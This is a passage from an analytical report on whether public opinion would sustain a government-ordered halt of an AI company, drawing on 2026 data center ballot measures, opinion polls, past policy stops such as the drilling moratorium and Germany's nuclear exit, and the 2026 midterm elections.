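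Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the requirements would burden a small city financially and could affect businesses other than data centers. The regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against the amendment, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, complained that the ballot summary made it sound so burdensome that an uninformed voter would reject it. The amendment lost by 325 votes to 105.

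Harwood rejected a request for reviews and hearings by three to one, even though other towns passed complete bans the same day. Greenwood suggests that Harwood faced a different choice because its data center was already going ahead and the amendment applied to more than data centers. The existing project cannot be the whole explanation, since Trenton passed its limit while the developer Prologis had a data center under construction there.

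The opposing campaign may have mattered more. Business groups also fought the measure in Janesville, where support was well below Trenton's. By contrast, when Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June 2026, the measure had no formal opposition and the developer had already withdrawn, according to the magazine Governing. But the Janesville and Harwood measures also covered projects other than data centers, so the effects of the campaigns and the wording can't be separated.

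Ruddock reports that a group tied to the AI industry's main political fund spent heavily in Ohio, but its side lost all 21 measures there. Harwood's mayor argued more specifically that the rules would cost the town money. An official who ordered a halt would have more to fear from an argument like that, especially from a trusted local figure, than from general advertising about innovation.

### What polls add

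The ballot results are close to those of national polls. In a poll for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, 2026, YouGov found that 60 percent of Americans would oppose building a data center in their community and 24 percent would support it. Among Republicans, 52 percent were opposed, as were 64 percent of Democrats. Stanciuc reported that opposition was 76 percent among voters in a November NBC News exit poll. In Ohio, 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, according to Trapnell.

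Opposition seems to have grown quickly. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Nine months later, 24 percent supported local construction in YouGov's poll. The questions differed, so some of that drop may not be real. But the Annenberg surveys described earlier asked the same question twice and found that opposition rose by about 12 points in four months. Opinions that form this quickly may also change quickly if electricity prices fall or developers offer better terms.

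In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, support for a local ban fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with AI rules. At least a third of the ban's supporters therefore preferred it only when the alternative was a center without such rules.

Most ballot measures offered no such alternative. Voters could only ban data centers or keep existing local law, a choice closer to the institute's version without rules. Excluding unsure respondents, the ban won 73 percent in that version and 45 percent in the version with rules. In the November votes, 77 percent of voters opposed data centers, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). The ballot majorities are therefore compatible with the public accepting many of the same projects under stricter conditions.

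The institute says that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept" a local data center with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question that offered only a regulated center or an unregulated one, so people who wanted neither could express that only by answering "not sure". The 47 percent who chose a regulated center over a ban are a better measure of acceptance.

Rules may also do less to win over a town than the poll suggests. Kertscher's *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin village turned down the data center even though its developer had offered wider-ranging community investments and protections than any developer before it. The rules in the poll, however, covered AI safety, security and retraining, but not water, noise or electricity bills. Rules that also covered those might have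 beaten the ban by more.

### What carries over to a halt

Many people voted against data centers for reasons other than the pace of AI. Trapnell lists their worries as the water, electricity and land that data centers use, the noise from cooling systems and generators, and the pressure on local utilities. Jamil Davis, who organized voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

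Resentment at being left out also influenced the votes. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more openness about data center projects, told Schulz that voters were "tired of being cut out" and of hearing about projects too late. A governor who ordered a halt overnight would be making another large decision without consulting them. Those voters might forgive that in an emergency, but their votes did not give officials a mandate to act alone.

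Residents of a town that bans data centers can still use AI, and the company may build elsewhere. YouGov found that 60 percent of Americans opposed a new data center in their own community, while 48 percent thought new data centers were bad for the country. At least 12 percent therefore opposed a local data center without thinking that new ones were bad for the country. These people might vote for a local ban but oppose any national policy that slowed AI.

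The places that voted were also unusual. Mahoney reported that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, and campaigners generally put a question on the ballot where they expect to win. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, partly because of Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. A town that welcomed a data center would have had little reason to hold a vote. But the national exit poll and the Ohio poll found opposition nearly as high as in these towns, so the choice of places probably did not create the majority. It may have had more effect on how committed voters were, because these towns had residents willing to organize a campaign.

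The residents' effort is the most encouraging part of the results for anyone who relies on the counterweight argument. In a 2024 survey by Battiston and colleagues, only about 3 percent of respondents signed an online petition about AI and automation. Two years later, residents of small towns were drafting charter amendments, collecting signatures and knocking on doors. They had a local grievance and a clear way to act on it, and a halt of one company might offer neither. Ballotpedia (2026) listed only two statewide data center measures introduced as of August 2026, so there was not yet a comparable movement at the state level, where a governor would act.

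The difference between promised and existing benefits probably matters most. None of the November measures on Bonatesta's list ordered a running data center to close. The jobs at stake had not been filled, so nobody would lose a job they already held. A ban also protected voters' surroundings from change, whereas a halt to AI would itself be a change. These votes are therefore more relevant to an order against training the next model than to one withdrawing a model already in use, which would be more like closing a working data center and dismissing its staff.

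## Past stops that the public backed and then paid for

The third premise of the counterweight argument concerns people who lose something they already have, which doesn't happen when a town rejects a proposed data center. The best evidence on it comes from older cases in which a government stopped an activity, or tried to, with the public largely behind it. In the five cases below, support usually lasted through the first weeks or months, then fell as the danger faded, bills arrived or politicians turned against the policy. In two cases it fell before anyone had paid anything.

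People may tolerate a loss better if they can see the danger that justifies it, or if someone compensates them. Losses that fall on one industry or region don't affect most voters, but they give the people who bear them a strong reason to fight the stop. Many voters take their view from party leaders, so a stop that both parties defend should be safer than one they disagree about.

### Stay-at-home orders in 2020

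California ordered its residents to stay home on March 19, 2020, and most other states followed within three weeks. In a Pew survey from the same week, 71 percent of Americans said it was necessary to close most businesses other than grocery stores and pharmacies.

Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.7 percent in April, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. Pew asked people in early April, and again around the start of May, whether they worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly or not quickly enough. More than 30 million people had filed for unemployment benefits by the second survey, but the share more worried about lifting restrictions too quickly had gone from 66 to 68 percent. This case supports the third premise more strongly than any other here.

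But Congress had softened the loss by adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned at work. The orders were also not the main reason people stopped spending. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare neighboring areas under different rules. They found that visits to businesses fell by about 60 percent, and that legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those percentage points. A waiter who lost a job in April 2020 could therefore reasonably blame the virus, but an engineer laid off after an AI halt would know that the governor had ordered it.

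The parties moved further apart within a month. On April 17 President Trump tweeted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" in support of protesters against Governor Gretchen Whitmer's orders. Between Pew's two surveys, the share of Republicans who feared that restrictions would be lifted too quickly fell from 51 to 47 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 81 to 87 percent. All states had begun to reopen by late May.

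Opinion never fully turned against the restrictions. In a Pew survey published in February 2025, 44 percent said the restrictions in their area had been about right, 18 percent wanted more and 38 percent fewer. Voters did not consistently punish governors either. Whitmer won reelection in 2022 by more than ten points, and Newsom won about 62 percent of the vote in a 2021 recall that drew heavily on anger about his pandemic rules. But Brian Kemp of Georgia, who reopened early, also won comfortably.

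### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for the oil company BP off Louisiana, exploded and killed 11 people. Oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. On May 28 the Interior Department suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months.

The drilling moratorium was narrower than its reputation suggests. It stopped work on 33 rigs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a page of text from the national commission on the spill. But 591 deepwater wells and more than 4,500 shallow ones kept producing oil. A rough equivalent in AI would be an order that stopped a company from training its next model but let it keep selling its current ones.

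Most Americans at first approved of suspending new offshore drilling for six months. PollingReport, an archive of poll questions, lists a CNN poll of June 16 in which 58 percent approved and 41 percent disapproved. An ABC News/Washington Post poll in early July found 56 percent in favor and 39 percent opposed. A Marist poll taken between the two found a nearly even split, 46 to 45 percent, but its question mentioned drilling in "currently protected areas", so some respondents may have had a different policy in mind.

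In the same month, the news agency Bloomberg reported that most Americans opposed the moratorium, citing a poll in which 73 percent of respondents thought a ban unnecessary. According to SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, the pollster had offered two views, either that the spill proved offshore drilling was too dangerous to allow in US waters or that it was a "freak accident" and drilling could be made safer. Mother Jones' *Bloomberg’s Bad Oil Drilling Poll* (2010) objected that a question about a flat ban could not measure opinion on a temporary suspension. The objection is right, and the two polls are consistent. Only 31 percent told ABC and the Post that they wanted less offshore drilling once the six months were over, so many people evidently supported the pause because they expected it to end.

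BP capped the well in mid-July. By mid-August the public was evenly divided over whether to keep the moratorium, according to Gallup's *Americans Divided About Future Gulf Drilling* (2010). Two-thirds of Republicans wanted to lift it, and 64 percent of Democrats wanted to keep it. Gallup worded its question differently, which may explain some of the drop since July, and the margin of error was five points because only half the sample was asked. Still, the timing suggests that support weakened once people stopped seeing live pictures of the leak.

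Public support for the moratorium did little to help President Barack Obama, who ordered it. In the July poll, 56 percent supported the moratorium but only 41 percent approved of his handling of the spill, so at least 15 percent backed the order without approving of his performance. In CNN's June poll, two-thirds said Obama had not been tough enough on BP. An official who halts an AI company after an accident could face the same problem, since voters may agree with the order and still ask why the government let the accident happen.

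#### Jobs and opinion on the Gulf Coast

The Interior Department first estimated that the moratorium could temporarily eliminate 23,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. In September a report by several federal agencies, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), lowered the figure to between 8,000 and 12,000. The earlier studies had assumed that drilling companies would dismiss all their crews, but most companies kept them. In Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, 820 of the more than 300,000 continuing unemployment claims were related to the moratorium.

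The administration was in effect assessing its own decision, and Louisiana officials attacked the method. The claims left out self-employed workers, who could not claim benefits, and hiring for the cleanup hid some losses. But employment in the five Louisiana parishes (counties) most dependent on drilling rose by 0.7 percent between April and July, about as much as in the rest of the country. The losses were probably much smaller than people feared in June. A company is more likely to keep paying idle staff if it knows when work can restart, and the same would be true of an AI company ordered to halt until a set date.

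The political reaction reflected fear of losses more than the losses themselves. Mississippi's Republican governor, Haley Barbour, said on television in June that the moratorium was worse than the spill. Grist's *Public support for offshore drilling continues to plummet* (2010), a piece by a clean-energy advocate, cited the CNN numbers in response, but they did not help the moratorium's case in Mississippi. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a Democrat like the president, told the commission that the moratorium had "created a second economic disaster" that could become larger than the first. She also chaired a hearing on the damage to small businesses, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *The Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2013).

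Most Louisiana voters supported offshore drilling even while oil from the BP spill was still coming ashore. Jensen's *Louisianans Support Off-Shore Drilling* reports a June poll by Public Policy Polling in which 77 percent supported drilling off the state's coast and 12 percent opposed it, even though 53 percent were angrier at BP and only 29 percent were angrier at the federal government. Jensen's *Oil Drilling Support Nearly Unanimous in Louisiana* found 82 percent in support in August, and more people said the spill had increased their support for drilling than said it had reduced it. The August sample was more Republican, so support may not have risen. Neither poll asked about the moratorium itself, though it seems very unlikely to have been popular.

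The same disaster moved opinion the other way in Florida, where the economy depends on beaches and includes almost no offshore drilling. Support there for more drilling fell from 66 to 42 percent in about six weeks, according to HuffPost's *Support For Offshore Drilling Plummets In Florida*.

A federal judge blocked the moratorium on June 22, and the Interior Department issued a revised one three weeks later. The department lifted that one in October, ahead of schedule, after publishing new safety rules. Some companies complained that the rules amounted to a "de facto moratorium", because nobody could get a permit without meeting them.

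### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In October 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. Five months later an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within three days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid. In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. A small majority of Germans approved of that timetable in polling for the broadcaster ARD, and the parties disagreed mainly about whether it was fast enough.

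For ten years, voters noticed little harm from Germany's exit from nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the exit did billions in damage every year, mostly through deaths from air pollution as coal plants replaced some of the lost power. But nobody could identify which deaths it had caused. Merkel's party won the next national election, in 2013, with its best result in more than two decades.

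Then Russia cut its gas deliveries, and the average wholesale price of electricity in Germany rose from about €97 per megawatt-hour in 2021 to about €235 in 2022. In ARD's poll of August 2022, only 15 percent still wanted to close the last three reactors on schedule. Another 41 percent wanted to run them for a few extra months, and 41 percent wanted to keep nuclear power for the long term. Leading Christian Democrats now campaigned against the exit their own party had ordered. Chancellor Olaf Scholz extended the deadline by three and a half months and closed the plants in April 2023. In an ARD poll that month, 59 percent of Germans said the exit was wrong and 34 percent said it was right.

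The exit did not cause the price shock. The three remaining reactors supplied about 6 percent of Germany's electricity, and keeping them would have lowered prices only a little. Voters turned against the policy anyway, because it had removed power plants that would have been useful during the crisis. An AI halt could lose support in the same way if share prices crashed or a rival country announced a breakthrough a year after the order, even if the event was unrelated to the halt.

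Compensation did little to help because it went to the power companies rather than to households. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion for the early closures, which ended their lawsuits. Households received help with their energy bills only after prices had risen sharply.

### Washington State's carbon taxes

In 2016 and 2018, Washington State voted on taxing the carbon dioxide released by burning fuels. Like a halt, a carbon tax requires voters to accept a cost now to avoid a danger that is mostly in the future, though it does not stop anything. The 2016 proposal, which would have returned the money to the public mainly through a lower sales tax, lost by 59 to 41 percent. The 2018 proposal, which would have spent the money on clean energy and other environmental projects, lost by 57 to 43.

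In a Crosscut/Elway poll a month before the second vote, 50 percent of respondents were in favor and 36 percent against. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor estimated that the campaigns lowered support for the two taxes by about 20 percentage points, compared with what surveys would have predicted. Opponents of the 2018 proposal, chiefly oil companies, spent more than $30 million.

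*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2023), the published version of the study, found that the average voter was opposed partly because people expected to pay more for energy. Those expected costs helped push statewide support below half. Ideology, measured by how each precinct voted on other initiatives, explained 90 percent of the variation in opposition between precincts.

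The ideological gap on AI is smaller so far, since majorities of both parties say AI is developing too fast. A campaign over a halt could widen that gap, and the halt would have an expected cost from the start.

Washington also provides the best counterexample to the idea that support always shrinks once people have to pay. In 2021 the state legislature passed a cap on emissions that made companies buy permits, and critics blamed it for adding up to 50 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline. In November 2024 voters rejected a repeal of the program by 62 to 38 percent. By then the permits had paid for transit, ferries and energy rebates, which people would have lost. Loss aversion may partly explain why voters kept a working law despite a cost that had defeated two proposals. This suggests that AI safety rules already in force would be easier to defend than a sudden order to halt, even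 if the order cost voters less.

### The TikTok ban that never quite happened

TikTok is the only one of the five cases in which the government singled out one company's product. President Trump first ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business in 2020, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The Biden administration withdrew some of Trump's orders in 2021, and in April 2024 Congress passed a spending package that included a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok*.

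Public support for a TikTok ban was already falling. In March 2023, 50 percent of US adults supported a ban and 22 percent opposed it. Support fell to 38 percent that autumn and 32 percent by the summer of 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s possible US ban losing support among Americans, Pew survey finds*. Congress therefore acted with wide majorities in both parties when fewer than four in ten adults supported a ban. In early 2025, 34 percent supported it, 32 percent opposed it and 33 percent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025).

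Only 12 percent of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45 percent of other adults. Users' self-interest can't explain the whole decline in support, because support also fell among people who did not use the app. They seem to have become less afraid of it. The share of Americans who saw TikTok as a threat to national security dropped from 59 percent in May 2023 to 49 percent in early 2025, and no visible harm occurred during that time.

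Most of the overall decline in support for a ban came between March and autumn 2023, before Trump turned against one in March 2024. His reversal therefore doesn't explain most of the decline, though Republican support did fall sharply over the two years.

The Supreme Court upheld the law, but officials then backed away from enforcing it. The app went dark for several hours in January 2025, until Trump promised to keep it running. Trump signed an order to do so on the first day of the new term and repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 TikTok's American business became a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 percent and licensed out its recommendation algorithm. Huamani (2026), in *Trump thanks Xi, hails himself for closing TikTok deal*, notes that the law forbids cooperation on the algorithm, so it is unclear how the deal complies. Trump hoped that "those who use and love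 TikTok" would remember the president who saved it. By August the White House had also lifted the ban on the app on government devices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026).

By then, more than 200 million Americans used the platform. An elected official had chosen to take credit for rescuing a popular product rather than for enforcing a law against it. The next official deciding whether to sign or cancel a halt order will probably remember that.

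### Four conditions, five cases

| Case | Danger visible | Losses concentrated | Losses compensated | Party leaders divided | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home orders | Yes | Partly, on service workers | Mostly | After about a month | Held for at least six weeks |
| Drilling moratorium | Until BP capped the well | Yes, on the Gulf Coast | Slightly | Within weeks | From a majority to an even split |
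| German nuclear exit | In 2011 | No | Companies first, households late | Not in 2011, but by 2022 | Reversed after 11 years |
| Washington carbon taxes | Hardly | No | In the 2016 version | Yes | Fell before the votes |
| TikTok ban | No | Partly, on users and creators | No | By 2024 | Fell before the deadline |

Public support was most clearly linked to visible danger. The three stops that followed a disaster kept majority support for at least several weeks when people were losing work, and for years when they noticed no loss. When the danger was a forecast or a matter for intelligence agencies, support faded before the policy began.

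Compensation looks less reliable. It probably helped in 2020, when money arrived in people's bank accounts every week. But the carbon tax that gave its revenue back did slightly worse than the one that didn't. That comparison is imperfect, because a lower sales tax is hard to notice and the state Democratic Party opposed the 2016 version. Louisiana's politicians kept opposing the drilling halt even after BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers.

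The losses were concentrated in Louisiana, where people were furious. Most of the country was undisturbed, and the national majority for the halt lasted into July. In Germany, energy prices hit everyone, and public opinion reversed. Concentrated losses may therefore do a president less political damage than widespread ones. Obama had lost Louisiana by almost 19 points in 2008, so he had few votes there to lose.

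Party leaders eventually divided in all five cases, so division alone cannot explain why support lasted longer in some than in others. How soon leaders divide may matter more.

Five cases provide only limited evidence. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and no two of these cases are alike in everything else. The cases are also famous partly because the public or the government changed course, and there are fewer polls about stops that people accepted and forgot.

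The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to an AI halt than anything in the table. The US government ordered it in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The plane was the best-selling aircraft of one of the country's largest manufacturers. The order lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion, and a supplier in Kansas laid off 2,800 workers. Neither party made an election issue of getting the planes back in the air. Passengers could fly on other aircraft and didn't want to risk a third crash.

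### A halt after a disaster and before one

A halt ordered after a disaster that people could trace to a company's model would meet the condition that seems to matter most. Party leaders might stay united behind it for a few weeks. The Boeing case suggests that support could last much longer if people felt personally at risk and customers could switch to a rival's product.

The other conditions would be harder to meet. The losses would fall mainly on the company's staff and suppliers, but would also reach savers through the stock market, and no program exists to compensate either group. Congress could borrow to pay people in 2020, but a governor has to balance a budget. A company that has just lost its main source of revenue is also less able than BP was to pay for the damage. California's governor would be in a worse position than Obama, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San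 Francisco. The people with the most to lose would be the governor's own constituents, though they would be a small share of a very large electorate.

The official would also have limited time. BP needed almost three months to cap its well, but engineers may contain a runaway AI system in days, and public support might start to fall soon after. An order still in force by then would need a reason other than the emergency, such as tests the company had not yet passed.

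A halt before any disaster would look more like the TikTok ban. The evidence of danger might be technical or secret, millions of people would be using the product, and the president would have an obvious opportunity to save it. Support for slowing AI starts higher, at 63 to 71 percent in the main polls of 2026, compared with 50 percent for banning TikTok in 2023. But those polls measured views on pace, and only 30 percent of adults chose a stop when Quinnipiac also offered them a slowdown.

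Germany's 2011 decision to close eight nuclear reactors is a mixed case. No German reactor had failed, but the disaster in Japan, about 9,000 kilometers away, was enough to make the public accept the closure of reactors that had been allowed to run a few months earlier. An AI accident abroad, or at a rival company, might likewise lead the public to accept a governor's order to halt a company that had not yet harmed anyone. The comparison is limited, though, because the closures did not interrupt Germans' electricity supply.

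## Whether AI changes how people vote

The fourth premise of the counterweight argument is that support for slowing AI is strong enough to change how people vote. The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which AI was prominent enough to test this. AI probably changed some votes, mainly through anger about data centers and electricity bills, but there is no good evidence that it changed many.

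### Measuring how much an issue matters

Pollsters have several ways to measure salience, and AI looks minor or important depending on which one they use.

The strictest measure is to ask people to name the single most important problem. Gallup has asked this as an open question since the 1930s. People answer in their own words, so an issue counts only if they think of it unprompted. In Gallup's readings for 2025, the category that covers computers and technology stayed at about 1 percent or less. Other pollsters offer a list, which reminds people of issues they might have forgotten. The polling firm TrueDot.ai did this in a survey of 1,952 registered voters in late October 2026. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports that only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked the subject 14th of 15. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest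 in a low number, but NBC News also found 3 percent that month when it asked about the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

Those two polls asked about data centers rather than AI itself. But respondents to a pre-election AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' most important issues were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran.

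A ranked list also captures issues that matter to people but aren't their main concern. In a method called MaxDiff, respondents see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, and the pollster combines their choices into one ranking. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), though it was rising faster than any other issue. That survey dates from March, before the summer's AI incidents and most of the campaign, so AI may have ranked higher by November.

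The third method is to ask people directly whether an issue affected their vote or would make them switch. It produces by far the highest figures.

| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, Oct. 2026 | Data centers 3% |
| Most important issue in your vote | TrueDot, Oct. 2026 | Data centers 3% |
| Ranking of 40 issues | Blue Rose, March 2026 | AI 30th |
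| Crucial factor in your vote | AP Voter Poll, Nov. 2026 | Data centers about 1 in 4 |
| Crucial or major factor in your vote | NBC exit poll, Nov. 2026 | AI and data centers 56% |

The 56 percent figure is a poor guide to how many votes changed. In the same exit poll, 90 percent said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, while 89 percent said so about the cost of living, 74 percent about the war in Iran and 73 percent about immigration enforcement. The five figures total 382 percent, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major factors.

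In an experiment by TrueDot, the share of people who said data centers influenced their vote depended heavily on how the question was worded. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centers influenced their vote. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between groups of this size, so most of the 24-point difference must come from giving people an easy way to say no.

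Even the 33 percent includes many people who did not change their vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully say that the issue influenced them, but they would have voted for the Democratic candidate anyway. Support for a politician can also shape voters' views on an issue. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters more often adopt the policy views of a politician they already support than switch to a politician who shares their views.

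Poll questions about switching votes in a future election are even less reliable. They present one issue in isolation, while real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, and respondents can say they would switch without having to follow through.

### The nuclear freeze, 1982–84

Forty years earlier, the nuclear freeze campaign had similar support and won almost everywhere that voters could decide its proposal directly. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Most polls found about 70 percent of Americans in favor, though support fell sharply when the wording of the question implied that the Soviet Union would come out ahead. Perhaps a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. Ten states voted on freeze measures that autumn, and all but Arizona approved them. The House of Representatives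 passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one in October.

President Ronald Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, and Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, endorsed it. Reagan won 49 states and about 59 percent of the vote. If 70 percent of voters still favored a freeze, then at least 29 percent of all voters, or about half of Reagan's supporters, favored it and voted for him.

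The economy had improved since the freeze movement's victories, with unemployment falling from above 10 percent at the 1982 midterms, when Reagan's party lost 26 House seats, to a little over 7 percent two years later. Reagan had also given worried voters reasons for hope by proposing a missile defense in 1983 and calling for dialogue with the Soviet Union in January 1984. People who feared nuclear war could vote for him without changing their minds about the freeze. In 2028, a candidate who opposed halting AI companies could similarly reassure voters by endorsing mandatory safety standards, which two-thirds of likely voters in June 2026 preferred to a ban.

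The nuclear freeze is an imperfect precedent because Reagan ignored a popular demand, while a governor who ordered a halt would be acting on one. His re-election in 1984 is direct evidence only that voters may not punish an official who defies a large majority. But opposing the freeze did Reagan so little political harm that supporting it would probably not have helped a president much. Opponents of data centers won their local votes in 2026, which, much like 1982, was a midterm year that went badly for the president's party.

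### Bores, Andrews and El-Sayed

The most expensive contest over AI policy in 2026 was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on the safety of advanced AI, finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that favors light regulation and has OpenAI's president among its donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

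Bores's defeat is only weak evidence that voters don't care about AI safety or that the industry can buy an election. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so people who wanted to vote on that issue had no obvious reason to reject him. And Bores lost even though AI-funded groups spent more supporting him than opposing him.

In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998. Leading the Future's funds had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. But the ads against Graham also presented her as a puppet of the president who cared more about promoting his data center than about reducing living expenses, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Voters could have been responding to the message about Trump or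 prices rather than the data center.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Lundry notes that in August a Republican campaign memo had reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. A party has little reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weakness in an internal memo, so this is better evidence than campaigns' public claims. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to pause approvals of new data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all included hard-line stances on data centers in their platforms.

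Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, came closer to campaigning on AI itself. He wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, and he called AI the most important issue heading into Election Day, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Even this campaign tied AI to jobs and affordability. El-Sayed also held a rally in front of the Saline Township site where OpenAI and Oracle were building a data center campus, according to *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026). No one could tell from the election result whether voters backed him over electricity bills or over superintelligence.

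Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, defeated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in Colorado's 8th district. Rutinel's record of regulating AI did not prevent him from winning. But Evans had won the seat by less than one percentage point in 2024, so a small national swing would have been enough to unseat him.

### What campaigns chose to advertise

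Campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so their advertising is a clue to what they believed would move voters. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules for technology companies, found "tech accountability" advertising in 136 races between July 1 and October 30: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democratic campaigns used such messages in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28.

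The group calls the Democrats' choice "profound and decisive" evidence that the message works. It is some evidence, because 125 campaigns are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, but many of them share consultants and a national party. The search terms included "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "data center". An ad about protecting children on social media would therefore count, so candidates did not necessarily campaign on AI in all 136 races. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption.

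By contrast, the two big AI-funded networks, Public First and Leading the Future, largely avoided AI in their television and digital ads, though they spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, Curi reports. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid an unpopular subject. Public First's choice is more surprising, since it supports the safeguards that most people tell pollsters they want. If AI safety were a strong reason for people to change their vote, Public First should have wanted to mention it. Its strategists apparently expected other subjects to work better.

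Some smaller groups disagreed. In October the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance launched ads about candidates' positions on AI in four states, and a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. By the end of the campaign, Democratic and Republican operatives were telling the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly, according to Reason.

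After the election, Reason also cited an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who advertised about data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats had less of a contrast to advertise. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races used the message more. Tech Oversight found the message in 74 percent of the districts where the Democrats' House campaign committee was promoting a challenger. A Democrat in such a district would normally get a lower share of the vote than one in a safe seat, whatever the ads were about.

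### The national swing

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and there were strong reasons to expect this without AI. As Garofalo acknowledges in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026), high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party all predicted a Democratic victory. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters said they meant their vote for Congress to oppose Trump (EconoTimes, *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose*, 2026). In the same poll, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

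A study would show that AI added to this swing only if it found that Democrats did better among voters who cared about AI than those voters' other views would predict. Most of the evidence that advocates cite does not show this. The polling firm Hart Research found that voters in battleground areas favored Democrats by 21 points on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats led on almost every issue in the NBC exit poll, so their lead on data centers may simply reflect how many voters had already decided to vote Democratic.

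Newsweek compared election results with its own ratings of lawmakers' records on AI. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election, Newsweek had rated 13 (87 percent) as AI "boosters". Interpreting that figure requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If that share was similar, support for AI made no visible difference. Newsweek also found that party predicted a lawmaker's position on data centers, so it is difficult to tell whether people voted against these lawmakers because they supported AI or because they were Republicans.

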